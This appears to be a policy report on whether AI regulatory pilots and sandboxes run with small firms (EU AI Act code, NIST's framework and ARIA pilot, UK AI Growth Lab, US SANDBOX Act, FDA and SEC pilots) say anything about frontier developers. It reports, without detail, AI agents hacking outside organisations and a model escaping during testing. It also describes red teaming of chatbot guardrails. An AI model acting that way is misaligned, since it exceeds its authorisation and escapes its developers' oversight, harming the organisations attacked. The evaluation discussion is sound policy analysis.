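The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would not penalise signatories that had yet to implement all their commitments. This was closer to a pilot of the code than any of the consultations, because the companies the code was written for carried out the actual duties while the regulator gave advice and held back from fines, much as in a sandbox. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. A public account of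 which measures the developers struggled with would be better evidence than all 1,600 submissions.

The grace period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The unit that will evaluate frontier models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

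The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while some developers of the most advanced models got questions about security. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

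The requests came soon after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response. So far it has requested information rather than imposed penalties. An open letter from three civil society groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges the EU to go further and build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves.

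### What a consultation can show

The incidents also exposed a gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The drafting involved more than 1,400 participants and three rounds of comments. Some participants may have raised this question, but the process did not settle it. People who read a draft mostly respond to what is in it, and some omissions are found only once the rule is in use.

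Consultations are much better at finding unclear wording. The Commission held another one, with 88 questions, on the Act's definition of an AI system and its list of banned practices, and used the answers in writing its guidelines. According to Burges Salmon's *What do stakeholders think about the EU AI Act?*, respondents wanted clearer meanings for terms such as "adaptiveness", "inference" and "autonomy", and worried that the definition could cover ordinary software. A single careful reader can spot such a problem, so it doesn't matter much that respondents choose themselves, or whether they work for a start-up or a frontier developer, since both have to apply the same definition. This kind of lesson from small firms transfers best, and a consultation can collect it from hundreds of them for far less than a sandbox costs.

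Self-selection is a serious problem when officials use a consultation to estimate how common or costly something is. Companies that expect trouble have more reason to write in, and all respondents know their answers may affect the rule. A firm that wants a lighter duty gains by predicting a heavy burden. A large developer that already does expensive safety tests might support a strict rule because it would cost competitors more. Both may be answering honestly, but their answers are poor forecasts of what they would do once the rule applied.

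Approval from the companies is also weak evidence that a rule prevents harm. When the code came out, Virkkunen recommended it to developers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. This is a good reason to expect developers to sign, but it gives the public no particular reason to feel safer, because a code with no requirements would suit developers even better.

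One way round these problems is to have companies try a draft before they comment on it. Gomes de Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, report on such a trial of the draft Act by Open Loop, a programme that tests proposed policies with technology companies. Meta, which has a stake in the outcome, supports the programme and so helped to pay for the evidence.

The Commission is now combining public comment with testing by volunteers. It has drafted a template for organisations that must assess how a high-risk AI system affects people's rights before they use it. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission also invited organisations that will have to complete the template to volunteer to test it. The volunteers can find out how long the form takes and which questions they can't answer, but they will be users of high-risk systems, not developers of frontier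 models.

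## NIST's risk framework and its pilot evaluation

In January 2023, while the EU was writing legal duties for AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, which is advisory. There is little sign that NIST tried the framework out on small firms before recommending it to everyone. In 2024, NIST began a pilot evaluation of AI applications called ARIA 0.1, which tested harmless tasks, such as keeping television spoilers secret, in place of dangerous ones. This raises a different problem of transfer, which is whether results from the harmless tasks apply to the dangerous ones.

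### Advice without a fixed limit on risk

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of every size and sector. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** work out how people will use a system and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce, avoid or accept, and act on that.

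The maker of a hiring tool might put one executive in charge, list the groups the tool could treat unfairly, test it for bias and then decide whether to release it. The framework leaves the maker to decide how much bias is too much, and one of its items tells organisations to determine and document their own risk tolerance. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST advises organisations to stop development safely when a risk is unacceptable, for example when "catastrophic risks are present". But each organisation judges for itself whether a risk is unacceptable, so two developers could both follow the framework and make opposite decisions about the same model.

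In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set risk limits for advanced AI and that developers prove they stay below them. One of their illustrative limits is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major global security risk. A start-up's good experience with NIST's framework would be poor evidence for such a rule, because the start-up would have followed a process without having to meet a limit set by someone else.

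Version 1.0 of the framework was still under revision in 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a 2024 companion document on generative AI and an April 2026 outline of one for critical infrastructure. The revised framework may also use a different name for AI, since NIST (2026) calls it "Super Intelligence" in a November draft on cyberattacks.

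### A software company and a city

NIST developed the framework through a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Like most of the EU exercises, this was a consultation and did not require anyone to use the framework first.

NIST has since published accounts from organisations that have used the framework, including a large software company, a city and a university project. None of these is a start-up, and there doesn't seem to be a published trial with start-ups elsewhere. The closest may be F. H. Kolo's 2025 study of mid-sized companies. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) cites that study as evidence that many organisations know the framework but haven't adopted it.

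The software company is Workday, which sells personnel and finance software to more than 10,000 organisations. According to Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, its staff compared their existing controls with the framework to find areas to improve. The company then wrote new guidelines for its AI products and a questionnaire for the AI tools it buys. It also set up an advisory board of senior executives and separated the reporting lines of AI developers from those of the people who oversee them.

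Workday had taken part in every stage of the framework's development and endorsed it at its launch, so it was an unusually willing user. In its account, Workday lists new procedures but doesn't report any change in errors, complaints or harm. NIST states in an attached notice that it doesn't validate any organisation's approach.

The City of San José, which has about 970,000 residents, was more critical. Officials graded the city's AI governance from 1 to 4 on each of the framework's 72 items. The average was 2.8 for Map, 2.3 for both Govern and Manage, and 1.7 for Measure. The exercise showed that the city needed a formal AI policy, staff training, a way for users to report problems and better testing of systems already in use. But officials found the process tedious. They could barely tell some items apart, so they gave those items almost identical scores and comments.

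The complaint about repetitive items should also apply to a frontier developer, which would work through the same list. The low score for Measure should not transfer, because San José buys most of its AI, while many of the Measure items concern the technical development of models, which is a frontier developer's main business. The officials also thought only a very mature programme could fulfil some items, and a frontier developer may well have one.

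### Three everyday tasks

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to NIST's pilot. The original plan, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), opened the pilot to anyone who had a suitable text chatbot and accepted the rules. Unlike the EU's sandboxes, NIST's pilot reserved no places for small firms. NIST also barred participants from advertising that they had taken part, so its pilot lacked one of the attractions of the MHRA's.

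Each application performed at least one of three tasks, and each task represented a more serious risk. NIST described some of these risks differently in the 2024 plan and in the instructions for testers that NIST (2025) published with the results:

| Task | What the application should do | Risk in the 2024 plan | Risk in the published instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Easier access to dangerous information, such as on biological materials | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
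| Meal Planner | Suit recipes to diets, allergies and tastes | Worse performance for some groups or languages | Harms from personalisation, such as bias |
| Pathfinder | Give factual travel advice | Confident false statements | Confident false statements |

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it ran a short script. The spoiler script had only three prompts, which asked for the plot of *Friends* up to a point just before Chandler and Monica become a couple, and then about the two characters' love interests. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip.

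Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues, judging among other things whether the application had violated a guardrail, meaning the rule on what it may and may not tell the user. The calibrated results contain 49 yes and 218 no answers, a violation rate of about 18%. These 267 judgments can't cover all 508 dialogues. NIST also gives an uncalibrated count of 185 yes and 445 no, or 29%, which leaves out cases where annotators gave no clear answer. The two counts may cover different dialogues, but a gap this large suggests that the result depends a good deal on who is judging and how.

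Neither figure shows how often such applications fail in normal use, because some of the testers were trying to cause failures. An application also violates a guardrail if it withholds something the user is allowed to know, so a chatbot that gives away a show's ending and one that refuses to name an actor's other shows both count as violations. Counting them together is fair for a television guide, but a regulator concerned with weapons would need the two kinds of failure counted separately.

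### How the tree of scores works

ARIA combines its ratings in what NIST calls a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to three examples, using feedback from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. Each answer becomes a number from 0 (least risk) to 10 (most risk). These numbers are the tips of the branches, and each step towards the root summarises the numbers from the step before.

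One example is an application for the spoiler task, built on an open-source model. Its field-testing score works out as follows:

1. The field testers' answers gave scores of 5.00 for being unhelpful, 5.00 for being incomplete, 5.00 for being dissatisfying, 1.67 for being inaccurate and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median, or middle value, is 5.00.
2. The annotators' scores for the same kind of session averaged 3.58.
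3. The mean of 5.00 and 3.58 is 4.29.

The other two levels work in much the same way, except that model testing has no human testers to question. The application's overall score is the highest of the three results:

| Level of testing | Annotators | Testers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2.29 | none | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |
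| Overall (highest result) | | | **4.29** |

Taking the highest result is cautious, because a bad score at one level can't be offset by a good one at another. But here the resulting headline score has little to do with spoilers. Field testers raised it because they found the application unhelpful, while their score for revealing spoilers was the lowest, and therefore best, possible. The annotators' score for guardrail violations under attack was much worse, at 5.40. Averaging it with eight other items, including how natural the conversation felt, reduced it to 3.75. The field-testing result was higher, so it became the headline score.

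Small choices in the arithmetic can also change the overall score. If the researchers had used the mean of the field testers' five scores instead of the median, the field-testing result would have been 3.46, and red teaming would have set the overall score at 3.55. The tree's advantage over a single published score is that anyone can follow its branches and discover this.

The travel application scored 2.88 overall and the meal planner 6.30, but NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications are not meaningful because each does a different task. The meal planner may be a worse product, or planning meals for people with allergies may be harder than planning trips. Its 6.30 also comes from the short model-testing script, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores in that testing come from small samples. They do not yet calculate margins of error, which is another reason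 they refuse to rank the models.

Even if the tasks had been the same, many pairs of applications would have no clear order. Greenberg and colleagues' mathematical definition ranks one tree below another in risk only if its score is no higher at any point. The spoiler application did better than the meal planner in model testing but worse in field testing, so neither would rank below the other. A regulator therefore can't use a start-up's ARIA score as a benchmark for a frontier model.

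### From spoilers to dangerous information

NIST has good reasons to test with spoilers. It can't hand out real personal data or instructions for making a pathogen, and Schwartz and colleagues argue that a harmless substitute preserves the way people extract information that a system should protect. Testers can attack freely and researchers can share the dialogues. Spoilers are also easier to judge, because almost anyone can recognise one, whereas it takes an expert to tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

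However, the result predicts how well an application protects dangerous information only if the application protects spoilers in the same way. In the spoiler task, the user names a series and a cut-off, and the application has to work out what that user may know, so the same fact may be allowed for one user but not another. For dangerous information, a frontier developer can instead train a model to refuse certain requests from everybody and add a separate filter to check the answers. A chatbot could therefore reveal *Friends* spoilers but withhold dangerous information about pathogens, or do the reverse if its developer tuned it for the spoiler task.

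The attackers must also be comparable. A field tester in the spoiler task doesn't want to learn the secret, so the guardrail protects the user, whereas a guardrail on weapons information protects other people from the user. Red teaming is closer to the weapons case because the testers were trying to break the rules. But an application that withstands ARIA's red teamers might not withstand someone who badly wants the information. That person might have specialist knowledge and spend weeks trying, or split the request into harmless-looking parts across many conversations.

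Higher stakes require a much lower failure rate. A television guide that gives away one ending in a hundred may still be a good product, but a 1% failure rate could be disastrous when the failure is giving out instructions that might kill thousands of people. Even if all 267 calibrated judgments had been independent and free of failures, the true failure rate could still have been about 1%.

The most serious obstacle is that models differ in what they can do. A fairly weak language model can know how a famous sitcom ends, and revealing it takes one sentence. Helping someone make a weapon may require the model to plan many steps, correct mistakes and explain techniques that are hard to learn from a book. The spoiler test measures a model's safeguards, but the risk also depends on its abilities. A strong model that passes the test may be far more dangerous, if its safeguards later fail, than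 a weak model that fails the test but can't help make a weapon.

An application that fails the test therefore deserves a closer look, but passing is very weak evidence that it is safe. NIST could check how well spoilers substitute for more sensitive secrets, perhaps fictional company records, by having the same attackers test the same applications with both and seeing whether the applications that leak one also leak the other. The pilot did not make this comparison, and seven applications would have been too few to settle the question.

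The travel task is a better substitute because it measures an example of the risk itself. An application that invents a landmark is making a confident false statement, though how often this happens may vary by subject.

NIST has not claimed that ARIA shows whether a product is safe, and its *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. But GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the results should inform future standards, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations. Standards that frontier developers have to meet could therefore rely on the inference from harmless tasks to dangerous ones, even if nobody states it.

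### The framework with simulated managers

Simons and Broniatowski stress-tested the framework without any real companies. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles at a lender: a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the person who runs the AI system. Each role had to apply the framework to three problems, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. The lender used either a conventional model that scores loan applicants or a language-model assistant for the staff who assess them. They ran every combination five times, and a separate run of a language model scored the 120 responses.

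All 120 responses turned the framework into sensible activities for the role, but far fewer connected those activities to somebody with the power to act. All 30 of the senior executive's responses received full marks for making that connection, compared with 3 of 30 from the person running the system. The type of AI also mattered, as the framework fully fitted the scoring model in all 60 responses about it but the assistant in only 33 of 60. The scorer found a plausible reduction in risk in 17 responses about the scoring model and 5 about the assistant.

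These figures describe how a language model writes about an imaginary lender. The large gap between roles also results partly from the scoring method, which gives higher scores for a connection to authority, because a senior executive has authority by definition. Simons and Broniatowski accept that they need to repeat the test with people.

Their hypothesis is still useful for judging pilots with small firms. In a company of ten people, the chief executive may also run the AI system and so can act on a problem directly. An engineer in a company of thousands may notice a problem but have no power to delay a release. If so, a trial with start-ups would make the framework look easier to apply than it would be at a large frontier developer. The results for the assistant suggest that a pilot could also be too optimistic if its scoring tools are narrow, because they may miss the difficulty of governing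 a system whose role changes as people come to rely on it.

### Versions for the most capable models

Researchers have also worked on adapting the framework directly for frontier developers. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommended it as a starting point because it was more detailed than the alternatives. But they wanted agreement on which of its activities matter most for frontier developers, and a catalogue of specific safeguards. NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity safeguards has about 1,000 entries, and they found no equivalent for AI.

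Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, supply some of the missing priorities in their version of the framework, which is mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It sets out nine high-priority steps as a minimum. It says developers should set limits on unacceptable risk, look for dangerous abilities by attacking their own models, and track important risks that nobody can yet measure. They should return to these steps before each major decision to develop or release a model. Developers still set their own limits, so this version doesn't provide the outside standard that Wasil and colleagues want.

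One of the nine steps assigns responsibility according to an organisation's information and ability instead of its size. Each organisation should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough of both, or much more than others in the supply chain. A start-up that rents a model would test its own product and leave testing for dangerous abilities to the model's developer. A small laboratory that trains a frontier model would have the developer's duties, much as it would under the EU's code.

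The Berkeley team tested an earlier version of its guidance on four leading models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*. It repeated the exercise with newer models for the 2025 version. Unlike most of the government pilots, these trials used the kind of model the guidance is for. They can show whether the guidance makes sense for such models and where a developer's practice seems to fall short. But because the team applied its own guidance to models that companies had already built, the trials can't show how much work the steps would have added during development, or whether a developer would have delayed a release because of them.

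## Proposals to turn sandbox results into permanent law

The pilots so far have mostly led to guidance, reports and recommendations rather than changes to the law. The UK government wants a faster route, in which ministers would suspend a legal requirement for a few companies and, if the trial goes well, change the law for everyone. A US senator has proposed a federal scheme that would also waive rules for selected companies but leave permanent changes to the usual process.

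### The AI Growth Lab

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on its plan between October 2025 and January 2026. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) describes a sandbox covering the whole economy, for AI products that existing law holds back. It would work in stages:

1. Parliament passes an Act that lets ministers create sandboxes. The Act specifies which rules they may change and sets "red lines" that they may not cross.
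2. Ministers create a sandbox for one kind of innovation, such as AI for assessing planning applications. They do this by secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers from an Act and which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend.
3. Each company in the sandbox gets a licence that sets out safeguards, monitoring and limits for its product.
4. The company tries out the product in the live market for a limited time. The Lab can stop the trial at any point.
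5. If the trial succeeds, ministers make the change permanent, again by secondary legislation.

DSIT was still considering the last stage and asked whether a successful pilot "would justify streamlined powers for making changes permanent". It said that existing processes would take considerably longer, but mentioned none of their advantages. It also asked how far the Lab would make it easier to develop or adopt AI, but offered no answer option for respondents who thought the Lab would make this harder. A simple count of the replies would therefore be a poor guide to support for the plan.

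One of DSIT's examples is medical scans. UK radiation regulations require a registered health professional to take legal responsibility for interpreting each scan, so an AI system can draft a report but can't replace the human reader. The Lab could suspend that requirement for a supervised trial of AI that interprets scans alone. However, DSIT also intends the red lines to include safety provisions, and these regulations exist to protect patients, so the Lab can't run this trial unless that red line has exceptions.

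### Places for global developers

DSIT planned to seek applications to the Lab from start-ups, large listed companies, public bodies and "global AI developers". The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses published in July, also describes the planned sandboxes as open to firms of every size, but leaves the detailed criteria to each sandbox.

A trial could therefore have the overlap that most earlier pilots lacked. To use that overlap, officials would have to report results by type of company. DSIT asked respondents how many people they employed, which the EU's AI Office had not done when it consulted on its code. But DSIT's highest band was 250 or more employees, so a regional law firm and Google would fall into the same group.

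Even if a frontier developer joined the sandbox, the trial would cover only a product that a rule restricts, such as an assistant for solicitors, and not how the company trains, tests and secures its models. None of the government's examples, which range from delivery robots to autonomous ships, deals with those activities.

DSIT had not decided who should run the Lab. Under one option, central government would run it with advice from sector regulators, and could draw on the advanced AI expertise of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Under the other, a lead regulator would run each sandbox, which DSIT expected to work better in highly regulated sectors. The central option seems better suited to judging whether a start-up's result would hold for a frontier developer, because those running it would know more about both kinds of company.

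### The government's case for trials

DSIT argues that many rules assume a person does the work, or that a product stays the same after its maker sells it. Reforming them can take years. A live trial would produce better evidence of what happens when a rule changes than the forecasts companies send to a consultation.

Keeping an old rule can also do harm. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), which explain its planned legislation, report that nearly 750,000 patients' scans went unreported for more than four weeks over the past year, up 31%. Demand for scans is growing by about 7% a year, while the government expects the number of radiologists to grow by about 3.9%. The notes also cite research in which AI did better than 78–90% of radiologists on certain prediction tasks. These are good reasons to run a trial, but the trial could still fail, because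 a system that excels at certain tasks can miss things when it reads every scan alone.

The argument for making changes permanent is that a company whose product worked well in a trial would otherwise have to withdraw it as soon as the exemption ran out. DSIT calls this a regulatory cliff-edge. Ministers could solve this problem by extending the exemption for the companies that did well, without changing the law for companies that nobody has tested.

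The economic evidence is weaker. DSIT expects companies in the Lab to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without it, and says sandboxes can bring products to market 40% faster. It takes both figures from a 2023 OECD paper, and attributes the second to the FCA's innovation programme, which includes the sandbox for financial start-ups. Of the two teams of economists who studied that sandbox, one found a far smaller rise in funding and the other found no significant rise. The 6.6 figure may be high partly because regulators tend to admit promising companies.

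DSIT also cites the FCA's programme as evidence that sandboxes bring exceptional returns when they modify statutes. But that programme covers one industry, and the FCA mainly gives guidance and waives its own rules. DSIT is extrapolating from it to sandboxes that would cover the whole economy and modify statutes.

### The step from a few firms to all

Under the July guide, officials collect and evaluate the evidence after a trial, and the UK government then decides whether to seek a permanent, general rule. It promises to do so only where the evidence shows that an approach is safe, effective and beneficial. But the guide doesn't include a step for checking whether other companies would get the same results.

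Suppose three companies each let an AI system read 10,000 hospital scans without a serious error. Each system's true error rate at those hospitals is probably below 3 in 10,000. That is strong evidence about these three systems, but a permanent change would cover every system that anyone later brings to market, and three is a small sample of those. Even if officials had picked the three at random, the result would be compatible with up to 63% of such systems being unsafe. In practice, officials would probably choose companies that looked competent.

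The licences' safeguards and supervision end with the trial. If the permanent law keeps only the relaxed rule, it is a different policy from the one officials tested.

Ministers could deal with both problems by writing the trial's conditions into the permanent law. For scans, the law could allow AI to work alone only if each new system has first passed a test of a given size and its owner monitors it afterwards. A frontier developer would then have to show that its own product is safe, so nobody would need to assume that it resembles the products in the trial. This would be slower than a general exemption, but much faster than waiting for Parliament to find time to reform the old rule.

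The people who judge the results will also be under some pressure to call the trials successful. Under DSIT's plan, the Lab both supervises the trials and recommends which changes to make permanent. The government has also set a target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25% before the end of this Parliament, which it would do by saving an estimated £5.6 billion a year. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) explains that the target concerns the cost of paperwork rather than the number of legal duties, but a permanent exemption would still be an easy way for a department to help meet it.

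Consultation could correct some of these mistakes, because companies and patients outside a trial can explain how their situation differs. But ministers may consult less in future, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) reports that they have been told public consultations are not always required. When DSIT asked what oversight the Lab should have, one option was a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts. Such a committee could provide the missing check if the law required it to compare the companies in a trial with those a permanent change would cover.

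### An advisory version, and a Bill still to come

The UK government has so far launched a much more modest scheme. Its *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, from June 2026, announced a scheme that leaves all legal requirements unchanged. Four bodies, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, help participants work out how existing rules apply to their products. Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* lists client confidentiality, legal privilege and data protection as examples of what companies might ask about.

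The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* was open to any organisation established in the UK or with a UK branch, according to its listing, so a frontier developer with a London office could have applied by the 27 September deadline. Participants get no funding, protection from enforcement or letters of comfort, which makes the scheme weaker than the FCA's sandbox. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) puts the first cohort at 10 to 12 participants, for up to nine months. The government was due to choose them by the end of October, and the scheme closes in July 2027.

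The advisory lab relaxes no rules, so it can't show what would happen if one were relaxed. It can still clarify what existing rules allow, for example whether a lawyer may paste a client's letter into a chatbot, and the answer would also help a frontier developer that sells to law firms.

The government needs the Regulating for Growth Bill, which it announced in the 2026 King's Speech, for the full version. The Bill would create sandbox powers for many technologies, including medicines, ships and AI, and the government says it will allow successful changes "to quickly be embedded permanently into law". The government also promises protections for consumers, workers and human rights, and denies that the Bill is about deregulation. In September the Chancellor, John Healey, said the powers would be ready to use in 2027. The government has thus answered DSIT's question about streamlined powers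 in its policy, but Business Quarter still described the Bill as proposed in late November.

### Waivers in the US

The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in charge of a federal sandbox. A company would name the federal regulation it wants waived or modified, and explain the risks of its product and how it plans to reduce them. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request. If the agency missed its deadline, the office could proceed as if the agency had no objection.

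A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The bill has no upper limit on company size, so a frontier developer could apply. After Cruz introduced it, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs.

The office would report to Congress on the waivers, and Congress could use the reports to decide which regulations to change. This step is slower than the British one and gives more people a chance to ask whether the results apply to other companies. But it matters less when waivers can last ten years, because a company with a waiver that long has something close to a permanent exemption, whether or not Congress considers the evidence.

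| | AI Growth Lab as proposed | Advisory lab | SANDBOX Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants get | Relief from specified laws | Advice from regulators | Relief from federal regulations |
| How long it lasts | A limited time, not yet fixed | Up to nine months | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| Open to frontier developers | Yes | Yes, with a UK presence | Yes |
| How a change becomes permanent | Secondary legislation | The usual process | The usual process, informed by reports to Congress |

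Utah has had a sandbox since 2024, in which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to enforce state rules more leniently while a company tests a product. One early agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025 the state passed a law on mental-health chatbots that requires, among other things, that users be told they are talking to an AI. The agreement was only a few months old, so the law can't have drawn on long experience of the product in use. Utah's case shows that a state can introduce new duties while also using a sandbox to relax existing rules.

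### How relief could reach frontier developers

Officials rarely argue explicitly that a rule will work for frontier developers because it worked for small firms. This argument appears in none of the British documents on the Growth Lab. DSIT comes closest when it uses figures from financial start-ups to promote a scheme that is also for global AI developers, but it is predicting commercial benefits, not safety. The European Commission used the same kind of evidence mainly to predict benefits for small firms.

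Results from small firms are more likely to be extended to frontier developers through the scope of a law. Suppose that a future sandbox relaxes a rule on legal advice for a dozen small companies, each with a few hundred clients. The trial goes well, and ministers make the change permanent for everyone. A developer whose general chatbot has millions of British users could rely on the new rule the next day, although nobody had claimed that the trial's results applied to such a developer. If the chatbot gave thousands of tenants the same wrong advice about eviction, it would cause a kind of harm that the trial was too small to produce.

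Ministers could reduce this risk by publishing a short statement with each permanent change. The statement would list the kinds of company that took part in the trial and the kinds the new rule will cover, and explain why ministers expect the same results from any kind that did not take part. If they have no good explanation, they could limit the change to companies like those in the trial until a frontier developer has also taken part in one.

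## Two earlier US pilots, on medical software and on share prices

US regulators have already had to decide whether a pilot's results hold for companies that were not in it. From 2017 to 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, worked with nine companies, ranging from start-ups to Apple and Samsung, to test a new way of approving software, but it could not turn the results into a general programme. From 2016 to 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, changed a trading rule for the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies, and it later used the results to support a rule for companies of every size. The SEC's pilot was therefore more useful for writing a general rule, even though it included no large companies.

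### Approving the developer as well as the product

The FDA normally reviews medical software one product at a time, under a framework that dates from 1976. Software changes much faster than the hardware that Congress had in mind. In its Software Precertification pilot, the FDA explored whether it could examine a company's general way of working and then ask for less information about each product. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) lists the main parts of the method:

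1. The FDA appraises the company's culture of quality and how well it is organised.
2. It decides whether a particular product needs a review before it goes on sale.
3. If so, it carries out a shorter review than usual.
4. Data from real use show whether the product remains safe and effective.

For the appraisals, officials talked to engineers, security staff, clinical experts and others at each company. They also looked at indicators such as complaints, defects and how often the company had to undo a software release. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concludes that these indicators were more informative than written procedures alone. That lesson probably applies to AI developers of any size, because a written policy doesn't show whether anyone follows it.

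The FDA planned two tests of the method. In the first, staff went back over old applications and replaced some of the usual software documents with appraisal results. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a detailed report, and a short summary raised more questions than it answered. In the second, the FDA would compare its ordinary review of volunteers' new products with mock applications prepared under the new method, but only the ordinary review would decide whether a product could go on sale.

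This design was sensible because it allowed a direct comparison without putting patients at risk. But it could show only whether reviewers had enough information to reach a decision, not whether the new method would make patients safer.

### Nine companies and few products

The FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because of a law on paperwork. Under that law, a US agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or organisations the same questions.

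The agency also had to limit formal use of the method to De Novo, the legal route for devices with no equivalent on the market, so it had few products to test.

Another problem was that the conditions the FDA sets in a De Novo approval also apply to later, substantially equivalent devices from any company. Conditions written for a pilot company's product would therefore have covered companies that had never been appraised. The FDA could not test the method on a broad range of products or confine the results to the products it had tested. The UK's planned AI Growth Lab could run into a similar problem.

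The FDA could not make participants hand over more information than existing law required. The companies volunteered a good deal, but the agency had trouble combining what they sent into a consistent, repeatable method. The early appraisals also had no fixed criteria, because officials did not want to settle the design too soon. Leaving the criteria open is reasonable at the start of a pilot, but it made the results too vague to support decisions about products.

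The FDA concluded that the method was impractical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. The legal obstacles were real, although an agency that asks for more power has an interest in blaming the law. New powers would not have solved every problem.

### What the mix of companies did not fix

The FDA gathered 250 indicators and metrics from the pilot, a public workshop, written comments and published research, and sorted the common ones into nine categories. It reports that very different organisations in the pilot used these common measures. This is the best evidence that part of the method could work more widely, and it comes partly from the pilot's mix of companies. If Apple and a start-up both keep records of defects, a regulator can ask both for those records.

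However, the same number may mean different things at the two companies. A start-up might receive few complaints because its product is good or because hardly anyone uses it. To interpret the indicators, the FDA would have needed to compare them, across many companies, with how safe the products turned out to be.

The method also rests on the premise, listed by the FDA, that a company with consistently good processes will produce safe software. To test this, the agency would have needed some companies with poor processes, but it designed the pilot for developers with a strong culture of quality. The results from the nine good companies therefore can't show whether an appraisal would identify a company with poor processes. The published findings are also general, to protect trade secrets, so outsiders can't check whether the appraisals worked differently at Apple and at a start-up.

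The FDA's most useful finding was that, for moderate-risk devices as a whole, appraising the company could not replace reviewing each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. Even for low-risk devices, the agency needed to do more work before it could say which ones were safe to approve based on an appraisal alone.

This finding should hold for frontier developers, because a careful company of any size can still build a product that fails unexpectedly. A regulator that approves of a developer's safety framework would still need evidence about each new model.

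### A larger price step for smaller companies

The SEC's Tick Size Pilot dealt with a much narrower question. At any moment, the highest price a buyer offers for a share is a little below the lowest price a seller will accept, and the gap is called the bid-ask spread. Investors who buy a share and immediately sell it lose the spread, so it is a cost of trading. Much of it goes to market makers, firms that earn money by standing ready to buy and sell.

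The tick is the smallest step between one quoted price and the next. In 2001 US markets cut it from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent. Some policymakers later suspected that the change had made trading small companies' shares less profitable for market makers, and so discouraged companies from going public. In 2012 Congress told the SEC to study this. SEC staff reached no firm conclusion, and participants at a public roundtable the next year broadly supported a pilot.

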